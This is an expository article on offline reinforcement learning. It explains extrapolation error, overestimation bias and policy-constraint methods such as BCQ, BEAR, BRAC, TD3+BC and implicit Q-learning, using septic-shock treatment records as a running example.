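# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and its use against hidden tail risk

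## Learning to act from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. It normally learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn only from a fixed dataset of decisions that somebody else made and their outcomes. Pessimism is a family of methods for addressing the problems that tend to arise in this setting. A pessimistic method chooses actions using deliberately low estimates of their value, lowered most where data are scarce.

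Medicine shows why anyone would accept the handicap of learning from a fixed dataset. Most reinforcement learning algorithms experiment as they learn. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) point out that this is harmless in a simulator but can have serious consequences when the experiments involve patients. Accurate simulators of patients are hard to build, but hospitals have years of records from ordinary care.

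One example is the treatment of septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors first give norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but they have not settled when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for starting vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, had already applied reinforcement learning to fluids and blood-pressure drugs in intensive care.

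### States, actions, rewards

A **state**, written s, describes the situation when a decision is made. For the vasopressin rule, it consists of 14 clinical features for each hour, including vital signs, laboratory results and organ support. An **action**, written a, is what the decision-maker does. The two actions here are to start vasopressin or not, and the choice comes up every hour for at most 120 hours. Designers can also define a larger set of actions. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier sepsis system that chose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five levels of blood-pressure drug.

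The **reward**, r, is a number that follows each action, and people have to decide what goes into it. Kalimouttou and colleagues combined hospital death with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide that teaches clinicians to appraise such studies, that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. They worry that the small rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for death. Twenty hourly reductions would offset the penalty for one death before any discounting. The earlier sepsis system gave a reward only at the end of the stay, positive if the patient survived. That avoids the problem but leaves the algorithm with one piece of feedback per patient.

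A **policy**, π, is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Following a policy from some starting point produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the **return**:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that using a discount factor of γ amounts to assuming that the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. With γ at 0.99 per hour, the value in the vasopressin study, a 20-point penalty 24 hours from now counts as about 15.7 points today. With γ at 0.90, which the researchers also tried, it counts as only 1.6.

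The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, meaning the return averaged over all chance outcomes. This average doesn't reflect how widely returns vary, so two treatments with the same expected return count as equally good, even if one occasionally ends in disaster.

All of this assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A decision problem with this property is called a **Markov decision process**. Real patients fit the assumption only roughly. Murray and colleagues note that the 14 features leave out recent trends and whether the patient received the right antibiotics in time, so two patients who need different care can have identical features.

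### Q-values and bootstrapping

The **Q-value** Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. In the hospital, for example, a Q-value could measure how well a patient will do on average if the team starts vasopressin now and then keeps to its usual practice. Given correct Q-values for the best possible policy, the best choice in any state is the action with the highest Q-value.

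Q-values obey a consistency condition, the **Bellman equation**. The value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever one lands:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that π picks there, and E denotes the average over chance. For the best policy, a′ is simply the action with the highest value, so a maximum takes the place of the policy's choice:

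Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over a′

**Q-learning** turns this equation into a procedure. It starts with arbitrary estimates. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′) it computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and moves the estimate Q(s, a) part of the way toward it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size η controls how far the estimate moves.

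The target contains another value estimate, and updating one estimate toward such a target is called **bootstrapping**. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a corridor of three squares and a goal beyond the third. Only entering the goal gives a reward, which is 1. γ is 0.9, η is 1, and every estimate starts at 0. On the first run that reaches the goal, the estimate for stepping forward from square 3 becomes 1. On the next run, the estimate for stepping forward from square 2 becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the run after that, the estimate for square 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

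No step from square 1 ever earned a reward directly. The method computed the 0.81 from the entry for square 2, which it had computed from the entry for square 3. This makes the method efficient, because a single success at the end affects the value of every decision that led to it. But errors spread the same way. If the entry for square 3 had mistakenly been 10, the entries for squares 2 and 1 would have been 9 and 8.1.

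A table works for a corridor, but 14 clinical measurements produce far too many states to list. Practitioners instead train a neural network to output Q(s, a) for any state and action, including pairs that never occurred in the data. This makes learning less stable. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a classic seven-state problem in which every reward is zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere. Bootstrapped updates still drive the parameters of even a simple linear approximation to infinity when the data come from a policy other than the one under evaluation. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and data from another policy the deadly triad, and offline learning with neural networks commonly has all three.

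### Actor and critic

Finding the maximum in the Q-learning target is trivial with two actions. If the action is a dose that can take any value in a range, or ten doses at once, every update requires a search. **Actor-critic** methods get around this by training two networks. The policy network, or actor, outputs an action for a given state. The value network, or critic, outputs a Q-value for a state and an action. Training alternates between them:

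1. The critic moves toward r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the actor's current policy.
2. The actor shifts toward actions to which the critic assigns higher values.

In the standard actor-critic algorithm, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) present it in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the actor's update draws states from the stored data but *new* actions from the actor. They add a comment in the code warning against reusing the stored actions. The critic's target also uses a new action from the actor, at the next state. This matters a great deal because both steps then rely on the critic's output for actions that perhaps nobody took in that state. Q-learning does this too, since its maximum runs over all actions, recorded or not.

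### What changes without new trials

The policy that collected a dataset is the **behavior policy**. In hospital records, it is a mixture of the habits of every clinician who treated those patients. Q-learning can use steps recorded by any behavior policy, even a bad or unknown one, so it seems possible to run it offline. Levine and colleagues give an example of a simple offline method that does this by loading the dataset into memory and setting the number of new interactions to zero.

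A learner with a fixed dataset can't correct its mistakes by trying actions. Suppose the estimate for starting vasopressin in a certain kind of patient is 5 and the true value is 1. An online learner that picks the highest estimate will start the drug, see a return of around 1, and revise. With a step size of one half, the estimate falls to 3, then 2, then 1.5. The learner tries the action because it overrates it, and trying it removes the error. Offline, if no such patient in the records received the drug, there is no observed outcome to correct the estimate. The estimate may drift as the network learns about other cases, but nothing ties it to the true value. Meanwhile, the maximum keeps selecting it, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

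Actions that the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state are **out-of-distribution actions**, and the resulting errors in estimated value are called extrapolation error. The proof that tabular Q-learning finds the correct values assumes that the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. A fixed dataset contains each pair only a finite number of times, and many pairs not at all. A dataset's **coverage** for a given policy is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that the policy would visit. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that the behavior policy determines an offline learner's coverage, and the learner cannot improve it.

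The vasopressin rule shows how far a learned policy can depart from the practice recorded in its data. In the training records, 908 of 3,608 patients (25%) received vasopressin. In records from 227 other hospitals, clinicians started it in 31% of patients, while the learned rule would have started it in 87%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81), which is encouraging, but this evidence comes entirely from past records. Murray and colleagues compare it with randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs, where the pooled relative risk of death was 0.95 with an interval that includes no effect, and they advise caution. They also note that, by the vasopressin study's own sensitivity calculation, a fairly modest unrecorded factor could explain the whole association. This problem is separate from thin coverage, and more records of the same kind would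 not fix it.

### Copying the clinicians

**Imitation learning** avoids overrated actions by not estimating values at all. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, trains a network to predict what the clinician did in each state, then takes the predicted action. It doesn't choose the action with the highest estimated value, which would favor overestimates, and it doesn't bootstrap, which would spread the errors. It is safe in the sense that it mostly takes actions whose consequences the hospital has already seen.

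Plain cloning also does no better than the average care it copies, and 44% of patients in the training records died in hospital. If some clinicians chose better than others, cloning cannot identify them because it doesn't use the outcomes. A policy can only do better than the data by sometimes acting differently from it, so trying to improve brings the risk of misjudging an unfamiliar action.

Even this safety is limited, because a copy makes occasional mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the records, where the copy is likely to err again. Levine and colleagues show that if the learner errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, the best possible guarantee on its total mistakes over H decisions grows as H²ε. If it can also collect correct answers in the states that its own policy reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For 120 hourly decisions and an error rate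 of one in a thousand, these bounds are 14.4 and 0.12 mistakes, ignoring a constant. These are worst-case bounds, and the typical copy will do better, but they show that a policy can stay close to the data in each single decision and still accumulate many mistakes.

### Two kinds of not knowing

An estimated value can mislead in two quite different ways.

**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of data, and more data would remove it. If three of the four patients given a new drug recover, a standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all recovery rates as equally likely gives an estimate of 67%, give or take 18 percentage points. If 300 of 400 patients recover, the estimate is 75%, give or take 2 points.

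**Aleatoric uncertainty** is the randomness in outcomes that remains however much data there is. Suppose an old drug has been given to a hundred thousand recorded patients, and three quarters of them recovered. The recovery rate is known to a fraction of a percentage point, but even another million records of the same kind would not show whether the next patient will recover. How much uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the records contain, since a new blood test might make some of it predictable.

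Value estimates for out-of-distribution actions are unreliable because the dataset has no examples of those actions in the given state. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value therefore favors actions whose values are overestimated. Existing methods address this problem by keeping the policy close to the behavior policy or by lowering value estimates where data are scarce.

Hidden tail exposure is the chance of a rare, large loss that is missing from or underrepresented in the data used to score an action. Even with a long record, the action may have a good average because the loss has so far occurred less often than it eventually will.

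A rare, severe loss comes from the randomness of outcomes, but not knowing its true frequency is a gap in the data, so the case is hard to classify. A clinician who has given a drug a thousand times without incident has plenty of data by any ordinary count, yet the drug could still be dangerous once in several thousand uses. It is therefore unclear whether methods built to distrust unfamiliar actions offer any protection against a familiar action that is rarely dangerous.

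## How maximization exploits missing data

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimates, and it cannot correct them offline. The size of the resulting error depends on how many poorly recorded actions the learner chooses among and how many decisions it makes in sequence.

### Where extrapolation error comes from

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trace extrapolation error to a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions the learned policy would visit. They name absent data, model bias and training mismatch as its causes.

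Data is absent when, as in the vasopressin example, no similar patient in the records received the drug. A network's estimate can then be arbitrarily wrong. In a table, the estimate stays at its initial value because no update ever changes it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the maximum in the Q-learning target can still select that entry if its initial value is high.

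Model bias affects even actions that the dataset contains. Suppose a treatment leads to recovery nine times in ten and to a crisis otherwise. If the records show five uses, there is a 59% chance that all five led to recovery. In that case, Q-learning learns that the treatment always works, because it treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities.

Training mismatch can cause errors even when the dataset is large enough. Training minimizes the average error over the dataset, so a state-action pair that makes up one record in ten thousand has almost no influence on the network. If the learned policy constantly picks that action in that state, it relies on an estimate that training barely adjusted. Giving rare records more weight can help, but not when the dataset has no records of the pair.

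For problems small enough for a table, Fujimoto and colleagues work out the error exactly. Let p be the true probability of moving to a next state, p̂ the frequency in the dataset, and Q̂ the value of policy π computed from the dataset. The extrapolation error e(s, a) is the true value minus the computed one, so a negative error is an overestimate. It obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

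e(s, a) = Σ [ p(s′) − p̂(s′) ] × [ r + γ Q̂(s′, a′) ] + γ Σ p(s′) e(s′, a′)

Both sums run over next states s′. The transition probabilities p and p̂ are for taking action a in state s, and a′ is the action π takes next. The first sum is the gap between true and recorded transitions, weighted by how much each outcome appears to be worth. The second is the error at later states.

If recovery in the treatment example is worth 10 and a crisis 0, with discounting already included, the first sum is (0.9 − 1) × 10 + (0.1 − 0) × 0 = −1, because the learner computes a value of 10 when the true value is 9. If the learner's estimate for the recovery state is also 2 too high, the second sum adds 0.99 × 0.9 × (−2), or about −1.8, and the learner overrates the treatment by about 2.8.

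The error disappears for every possible reward function only if the recorded frequencies match the true probabilities wherever the policy leads. One record of each relevant state-action pair is enough when outcomes are deterministic, but random outcomes may require infinitely many. A rare loss that has not happened yet therefore leaves a gap in the first sum, however often people have taken the action.

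Records of perfect behavior don't prevent the error either. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two buttons, in which only pressing button 1 in state 0 earns a reward. The dataset holds one record of the best button in each state, which is button 1 in state 0 and button 0 in state 1. They apply an older method that estimates an action's value from its recorded uses in similar states. Since each button has only one record, the method gives it the same value in both states. At γ = 0.9, button 1 gets about 5.3 and button 0 about 4.7. Each value is correct for the state where that button was recorded, but the resulting policy presses button 1 in both states, even though it earns nothing in state 1.

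### Why noise turns into overestimation

Suppose several treatments are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount that averages zero. Every single estimate is right on average, but the highest of them isn't. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. If n actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −b and b, the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

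b (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, the bias is 0.2. It is largest when the actions are equally good, and disappears when one action is so much better that the error ranges don't overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in robot navigation, where many movements are about equally useful, than in games where few moves are good.

Other kinds of noise also cause overestimation. In *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) derive this bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. They add that the bias grows with the variance of the errors, which can be much larger for actions with few records. Maximization can therefore overestimate values most where data is scarce.

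An example with 21 actions shows how severe this problem can be. Each action yields only an immediate reward, so there is no bootstrapping. One action has a true value of 0.5 and 100 recorded outcomes. The other twenty each have a true value of 0 and one recorded outcome. Every outcome includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner estimates each action's value by averaging its outcomes.

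The good action's estimate has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, so it will almost always land between 0.3 and 0.7. Each of the other estimates is a single draw with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of twenty such draws is about 1.87 on average.

A greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it chooses correctly only if all twenty draws fall below the good action's estimate. One draw falls below 0.5 with probability 0.69, and all twenty do with probability 0.69²⁰, or roughly 0.0006. Allowing for noise in the good action's estimate raises this to about 0.001. The greedy choice is therefore wrong about 99.9% of the time, and it typically replaces an action with a true value of 0.5 with one that has an estimate of 1.87 and a true value of 0.

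The greedy choice goes wrong because there are many alternatives with little data on each, even though all 21 estimates are unbiased. It would be wrong 31% of the time with one poorly sampled alternative and 84% of the time with five. If all 21 actions had 100 outcomes each, it would be wrong about 0.3% of the time.

Decision analysts have the same problem when they rank projects by estimated value. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that whoever picks the project with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It shrinks when the options differ, but with a gap of one standard deviation between them it is still 0.54, a figure Smith and Winkler corrected from 0.22 in 2007, even though the analyst picks the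 best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior expectations.

### How bootstrapping multiplies the error

In the 21-action example, the learner makes its mistake once. In a sequence of decisions, each target contains a maximum over the next state's estimates, so the bias can enter at every step. Suppose each update adds an overestimate c. The current value then contains c from this step, γc from the next, γ²c from the one after, and so on:

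c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, this multiplies the error by 10. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the vasopressin study, the multiplier is 100, so an error of 0.05 per step can grow to 5. These are upper limits, reached only if the same error occurs at every step forever. With at most 120 hourly decisions, the multiplier at γ = 0.99 is about 70.

Thrun and Schwartz saw the consequences in a simulated robot that earned 1 point for reaching a goal. With their most successful approximation method, learning failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or higher. With one less successful type of network, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, though the robot could never earn more than 1.

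van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated the effect with roulette. The learner could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. With γ at 0.95, and after 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued all the bets between $22.63 and $22.67. A step size that shrank more slowly brought this down to around $9.60, which is still absurd for a losing bet. In this case, there were plenty of data on every action. Random payoffs, a maximum and bootstrapping were enough.

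Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, trains two tables of action values on separate experiences. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. A lucky outcome in the first table's data doesn't inflate the target, because the second table wasn't trained on it. Van Hasselt proves that this method can underestimate values instead.

Suppose the 21-action learner could collect a second, independent set of outcomes and use it only to value the action it had already chosen. The estimated value would drop from 1.87 to about 0 on average, which is right for that action and too low for the best one. But the learner would still have picked the wrong action. And if an action is missing from the dataset, neither table has any evidence about it.

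With neural networks, the error can grow past the 1/(1 − γ) limit because c itself increases. Fakoor and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an overrated unrecorded action enters the target for a recorded one and raises the recorded action's estimate. Since the network generalizes, its estimates for similar unrecorded actions also rise, which makes the next target higher still. Suppose that raising the recorded action's estimate by 1 raises the unrecorded action's estimate by k. Each round then multiplies the error by γk. With γ = 0.99, the total error levels off at 100 times the original if k = 1, but the estimates grow without limit if k = 1.02, because γk is then above 1.

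### Two learners, one dataset

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic algorithm. In each of three experiments, a new DDPG agent learned from data that another agent had collected. The new agent acted in the simulator only for evaluation. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

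| Experiment | Dataset | Result for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything that another agent experienced in 1 million training steps, with heavy random noise (0.5) on its actions to add variety | Poor performance and highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The experience of another agent over 1 million training steps, with ordinary noise (0.1); both agents learn from it as it comes in | Much worse than the other agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
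| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained expert agent | Soon took actions that the expert would not; value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn |

The imitation result is easy to explain, since an expert's records contain few examples of anything but expert behavior. The final-buffer result is more worrying because the researchers had added the noise specifically to broaden coverage.

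In the concurrent experiment, which is the most revealing, two agents run the same algorithm on the same data but start from different random weights, and only one of them chooses the actions that produce the data. The agent that chooses the actions learns well and its value estimates are stable, so the dataset contains enough information. This agent corrects its overestimates by trying the actions it overrates. The other agent overrates different actions, and those errors go uncorrected because neither agent tries them.

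Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replicated this "tandem effect" on 57 Atari video games. The passive agent learned only from the active agent's data, and the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

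Their other experiments suggest that bootstrapping doesn't fully explain the failure. In one, they trained the passive agent on the same targets as the active agent. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In another, they started the passive agent as a copy of a trained agent and then trained it without the maximum. They also tried fitting the observed returns directly, with no bootstrapping. The network became accurate for the actions in the data but stayed inaccurate for unusual ones. When the agent then chose the actions with the highest estimates, its performance collapsed.

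They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it, and they attribute the problem to how the network generalizes from data with poor coverage. The maximum still matters in these experiments because the agent uses one when it acts. Removing the maximum from training stops errors from compounding, but a single choice among badly estimated actions can still do a lot of damage, as in the 21-action example.

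### When the error still appears

Standard algorithms sometimes work offline. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions, because the tasks are small enough for random behavior to cover them. Failures occur when the policy can choose actions that the data barely cover. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) note in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that small datasets make this worse, because they leave out more actions and neural networks extrapolate less reliably from them.

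*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to errors on poorly represented actions, which spread through the value updates. In *Frictional Q-Learning*, Kim and Lee (2026) find the same weakness in off-policy learning more generally, whenever the policy selects actions that its stored experience barely supports. They also note that the theoretical bound on extrapolation error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because values can be that many times the largest reward, and they multiply any error in the transition probabilities. The other arises because the recursion adds up these errors over later states. The bound describes a worst case, but it explains why guarantees are so hard to obtain for long tasks.

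Better data coverage doesn't solve every problem in long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard offline algorithms on up to one billion recorded steps of simulated robot behavior, a thousand times the usual amount. They removed goals that would require unfamiliar behavior and checked that the same data-collection method was good enough for easier versions of the tasks. None of the algorithms solved all four tasks, and every one failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving many cubes. Making the best algorithm's network up to 35 times larger didn't solve that task either.

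One experiment used a "combination lock", a line of up to 4,096 states in which one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. It compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate, which requires 64 times fewer bootstrapping steps. The ordinary version deteriorated faster as the line got longer, even though the data covered every state and action. The cause was small errors in each target, which accumulate over a longer line, rather than missing data.

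Longer updates also introduce error, because the recorded rewards include the consequences of the behavior policy's mistakes. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that every suboptimal action inside such an update adds a systematic bias, so no single update length works best for all the data. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the one-step updates and penalizes inconsistency between estimates far apart on a recorded trajectory. It matched or beat ordinary one-step learning at every tested level of noise in the behavior data.

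## Keeping the policy close to the data

A **behavior constraint** limits or penalizes how far the learned policy departs from the behavior policy, which helps the learner avoid overrated actions that it cannot test. A tighter limit gives the policy fewer unreliable estimates to exploit, but also leaves less room to do better than the people who collected the data.

### Choosing among plausible actions

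Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed alongside their Hopper experiments, is among the strictest of these methods. When a table can hold all the values, it makes one change to Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with the maximum over actions a′ recorded in s′

In deterministic problems, the method is guaranteed to find the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, provided the dataset includes at least one action for every nonterminal state that a recorded transition leads to. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behavior policy. The proof needs determinism because, with random outcomes, a few lucky records can still make an allowed action look too good.

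With continuous actions, almost no exact dose appears twice in the same state, so BCQ settles for actions that look plausible:

1. A generative model G, trained to imitate the recorded actions, proposes n actions for the current state.
2. A second network, ξ, shifts each proposal by at most Φ, in whichever direction raises its estimated value.
3. The policy takes the shifted action with the highest Q-value.

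π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), where a₁, …, aₙ come from G(s)

With one proposal and no shift, this is behavioral cloning. With unlimited proposals and shifts, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ also trains two critics and gives the lower estimate more weight in the target:

r + γ max over i of [ w min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − w) max(Q₁, Q₂) ]

If w is 0.75, an action with critic estimates of 4 and 8 gets a combined value of 5, so it ranks below an action with two estimates of 6. The critics' estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, so this weighting steers the policy toward states that are well represented in the data.

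Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three kinds of data on which DDPG had failed, and on 100,000 steps from an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy in all four cases. The only method that did better than BCQ was cloning, on the clean expert data.

### Same actions or same proportions

A distribution-matching constraint requires the policy to choose actions in roughly the same proportions as the data, while a support-matching constraint requires only that the data contain the actions the policy chooses often enough.

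Suppose clinicians in some state gave drug A to 5% of patients and drug B to nearly all the others. The estimated values of A and B are correct, at 10 and 2. Drug C appears in one record in 10,000 and has an estimated value of 20, but its true value is 0.

The **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is a common measure of how much the learned policy π and the behavior policy μ differ in the proportions of actions they take. It is the average of ln[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] over the actions π takes. If the learner maximizes estimated value minus α times this divergence, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α). A support constraint might instead allow any action that makes up at least 1% of the data.

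| Rule | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the clinicians | 5% | 95% | 0.01% | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, α = 4 | 28% | 71% | 0.7% | 4.2 |
| KL penalty, α = 2 | 61% | 21% | 18% | 6.5 |
| KL penalty, α = 1 | 2% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.2 |
| Support, 1% threshold | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

A strong penalty makes the policy underuse the good drug, A, while a weak one lets it choose the overrated drug, C. The best α does little better than 6.5. The support constraint does well because its threshold happens to separate A from C, but it checks only how often clinicians used a drug, not whether the estimate is right. It also gives A 20 times as often as the clinicians did, so patients' exposure to any rare harm from A is 20 times as high.

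Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, made the case for support matching. They bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, on average over starting states:

shortfall ≤ γ C(Π) δ / (1 − γ)² + L(Π) / (1 − γ)

Here Π is the set of allowed policies and δ is the typical error in a value update. C(Π) measures how far allowed policies can stray from the data, and L(Π) measures the loss from excluding the best policy. Loosening the constraint raises C and lowers L. At γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 9,900 for the first term and 100 for the second, so the bound favors a tighter constraint in long tasks.

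Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), trains several critics and solves

maximize E[ min Qⱼ(s, a) ] subject to E[ MMD(data, π) ] ≤ 0.05

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of sampled actions using a similarity function k, which is largest for identical actions and shrinks as they move apart:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

The x's come from the policy and the y's from the data. Kumar and colleagues report that, with only a few samples, this measure behaves roughly like the policy's distance from a uniform distribution over the data's support.

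The approximation is loose. If k is 1 for identical drugs and 0 for different ones, always giving drug A has an MMD of about 1.3 from the clinicians' proportions. Its MMD from an even split between A and B is still 0.7, far above the limit of 0.05. BEAR would therefore forbid a choice that support matching is supposed to allow, at least when the actions are this distinct.

BEAR still did better than BCQ in Kumar and colleagues' own tests, and did so consistently on a million steps from a partly trained policy, where BCQ often did about as well as behavior cloning. BCQ also did poorly on data from random behavior, where an ordinary actor-critic algorithm often did well because the data left few actions out. In *Offline Learning for Planning*, Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020) note that even BEAR can do worse than unconstrained deep Q-learning on such data.

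### Penalties for distance

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested which parts of these designs mattered. Their framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), subtracts a penalty αD for the distance between the learned policy and the behavior policy. The critic's target and the actor's goal become

target = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α D(π(·|s′), μ(·|s′)) ]

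maximize E[ Q(s, a) ] − α D(π(·|s), μ(·|s))

A simpler version penalizes only the actor. The version that penalizes both the actor and the critic also lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy will have to depart from the data. When D is the KL divergence, the penalty resembles the one that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training on human feedback.

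Wu and colleagues used four simulated robots, with five datasets per robot, each a million steps long. KL divergence, MMD and Wasserstein distance did about equally well, and penalizing both the critic and the actor was slightly better than penalizing only the actor. They found no evidence that support matching is superior. When they ran BEAR with its recommended limit, the learned policy almost never satisfied the MMD constraint, so in practice BEAR was applying a large penalty. They suspect that their data varied more in the states visited than in the actions taken in any one state, and they expect the distinction between matching the support and matching the distribution to matter more elsewhere.

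Tuning mattered more than the choice of distance. For each method, Wu and colleagues searched over six learning rates and five constraint strengths, and chose the best combination by running the policies in the simulator. A hospital can't do that, and it couldn't use the learned Q-values instead, because they didn't reliably indicate which policy performed best.

*BRAC+* (2021) shows mathematically that Q-values can diverge even when the policy update is regularized toward the behavior policy, and adds a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this.

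### One extra term

TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm that takes the lower of two critics' estimates. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to fixed datasets by adding a cloning term to the actor's goal and rescaling the state features. In the resulting method, TD3+BC, the actor maximizes

E[ λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ], with λ = 2.5 / (average |Q|)

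where a is the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between the two terms stable when rewards are measured on a different scale.

Because the cloning term uses squared distance, it pulls the policy toward the average action in the data, even if nobody took that action. If 95% of clinicians give a dose of 0 and 5% give a dose of 1, it pulls the policy toward 0.05. BCQ chooses among separate candidate actions, so it is less likely to pick a dose between the two that clinicians give.

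TD3+BC did well on D4RL, a collection of datasets from 2020 that became the field's standard test. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Averaged over three simulated robots, TD3+BC scored 107.9 on expert data, compared with 90.9 for behavior cloning. A version of BRAC scored only 3.4, although Fujimoto and Gu took that figure from earlier reports rather than rerunning the method. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers value estimates instead of restricting the policy, took more than four hours.

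They also found that policies trained online performed consistently from one episode to the next, while for every offline method they tested, including their own, the worst of ten episodes could fall far below the average. They suspect that the offline policies sometimes reach unfamiliar states and generalize badly there. A good mean score is therefore weak evidence that a policy will avoid rare disasters.

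### Learning values without unseen actions

All the methods so far ask the critic about actions that the dataset may not contain. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this during training. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) adds a network V(s) that estimates the value of the better recorded actions in a state. It minimizes

L_V = E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

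Here 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, V is the ordinary average. With τ at 0.9, recorded actions better than V count nine times as much as worse ones, which pushes V upward. The result is called an expectile. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action within the data's support.

In the drug example, ignoring drug C, V is 2.4 at τ = 0.5, 2.9 at 0.7, 4.6 at 0.9 and 8.7 at 0.99. The paper's experiments used τ = 0.7 for simulated robots and 0.9 for mazes, so in practice the estimate still depends heavily on how common the good action is.

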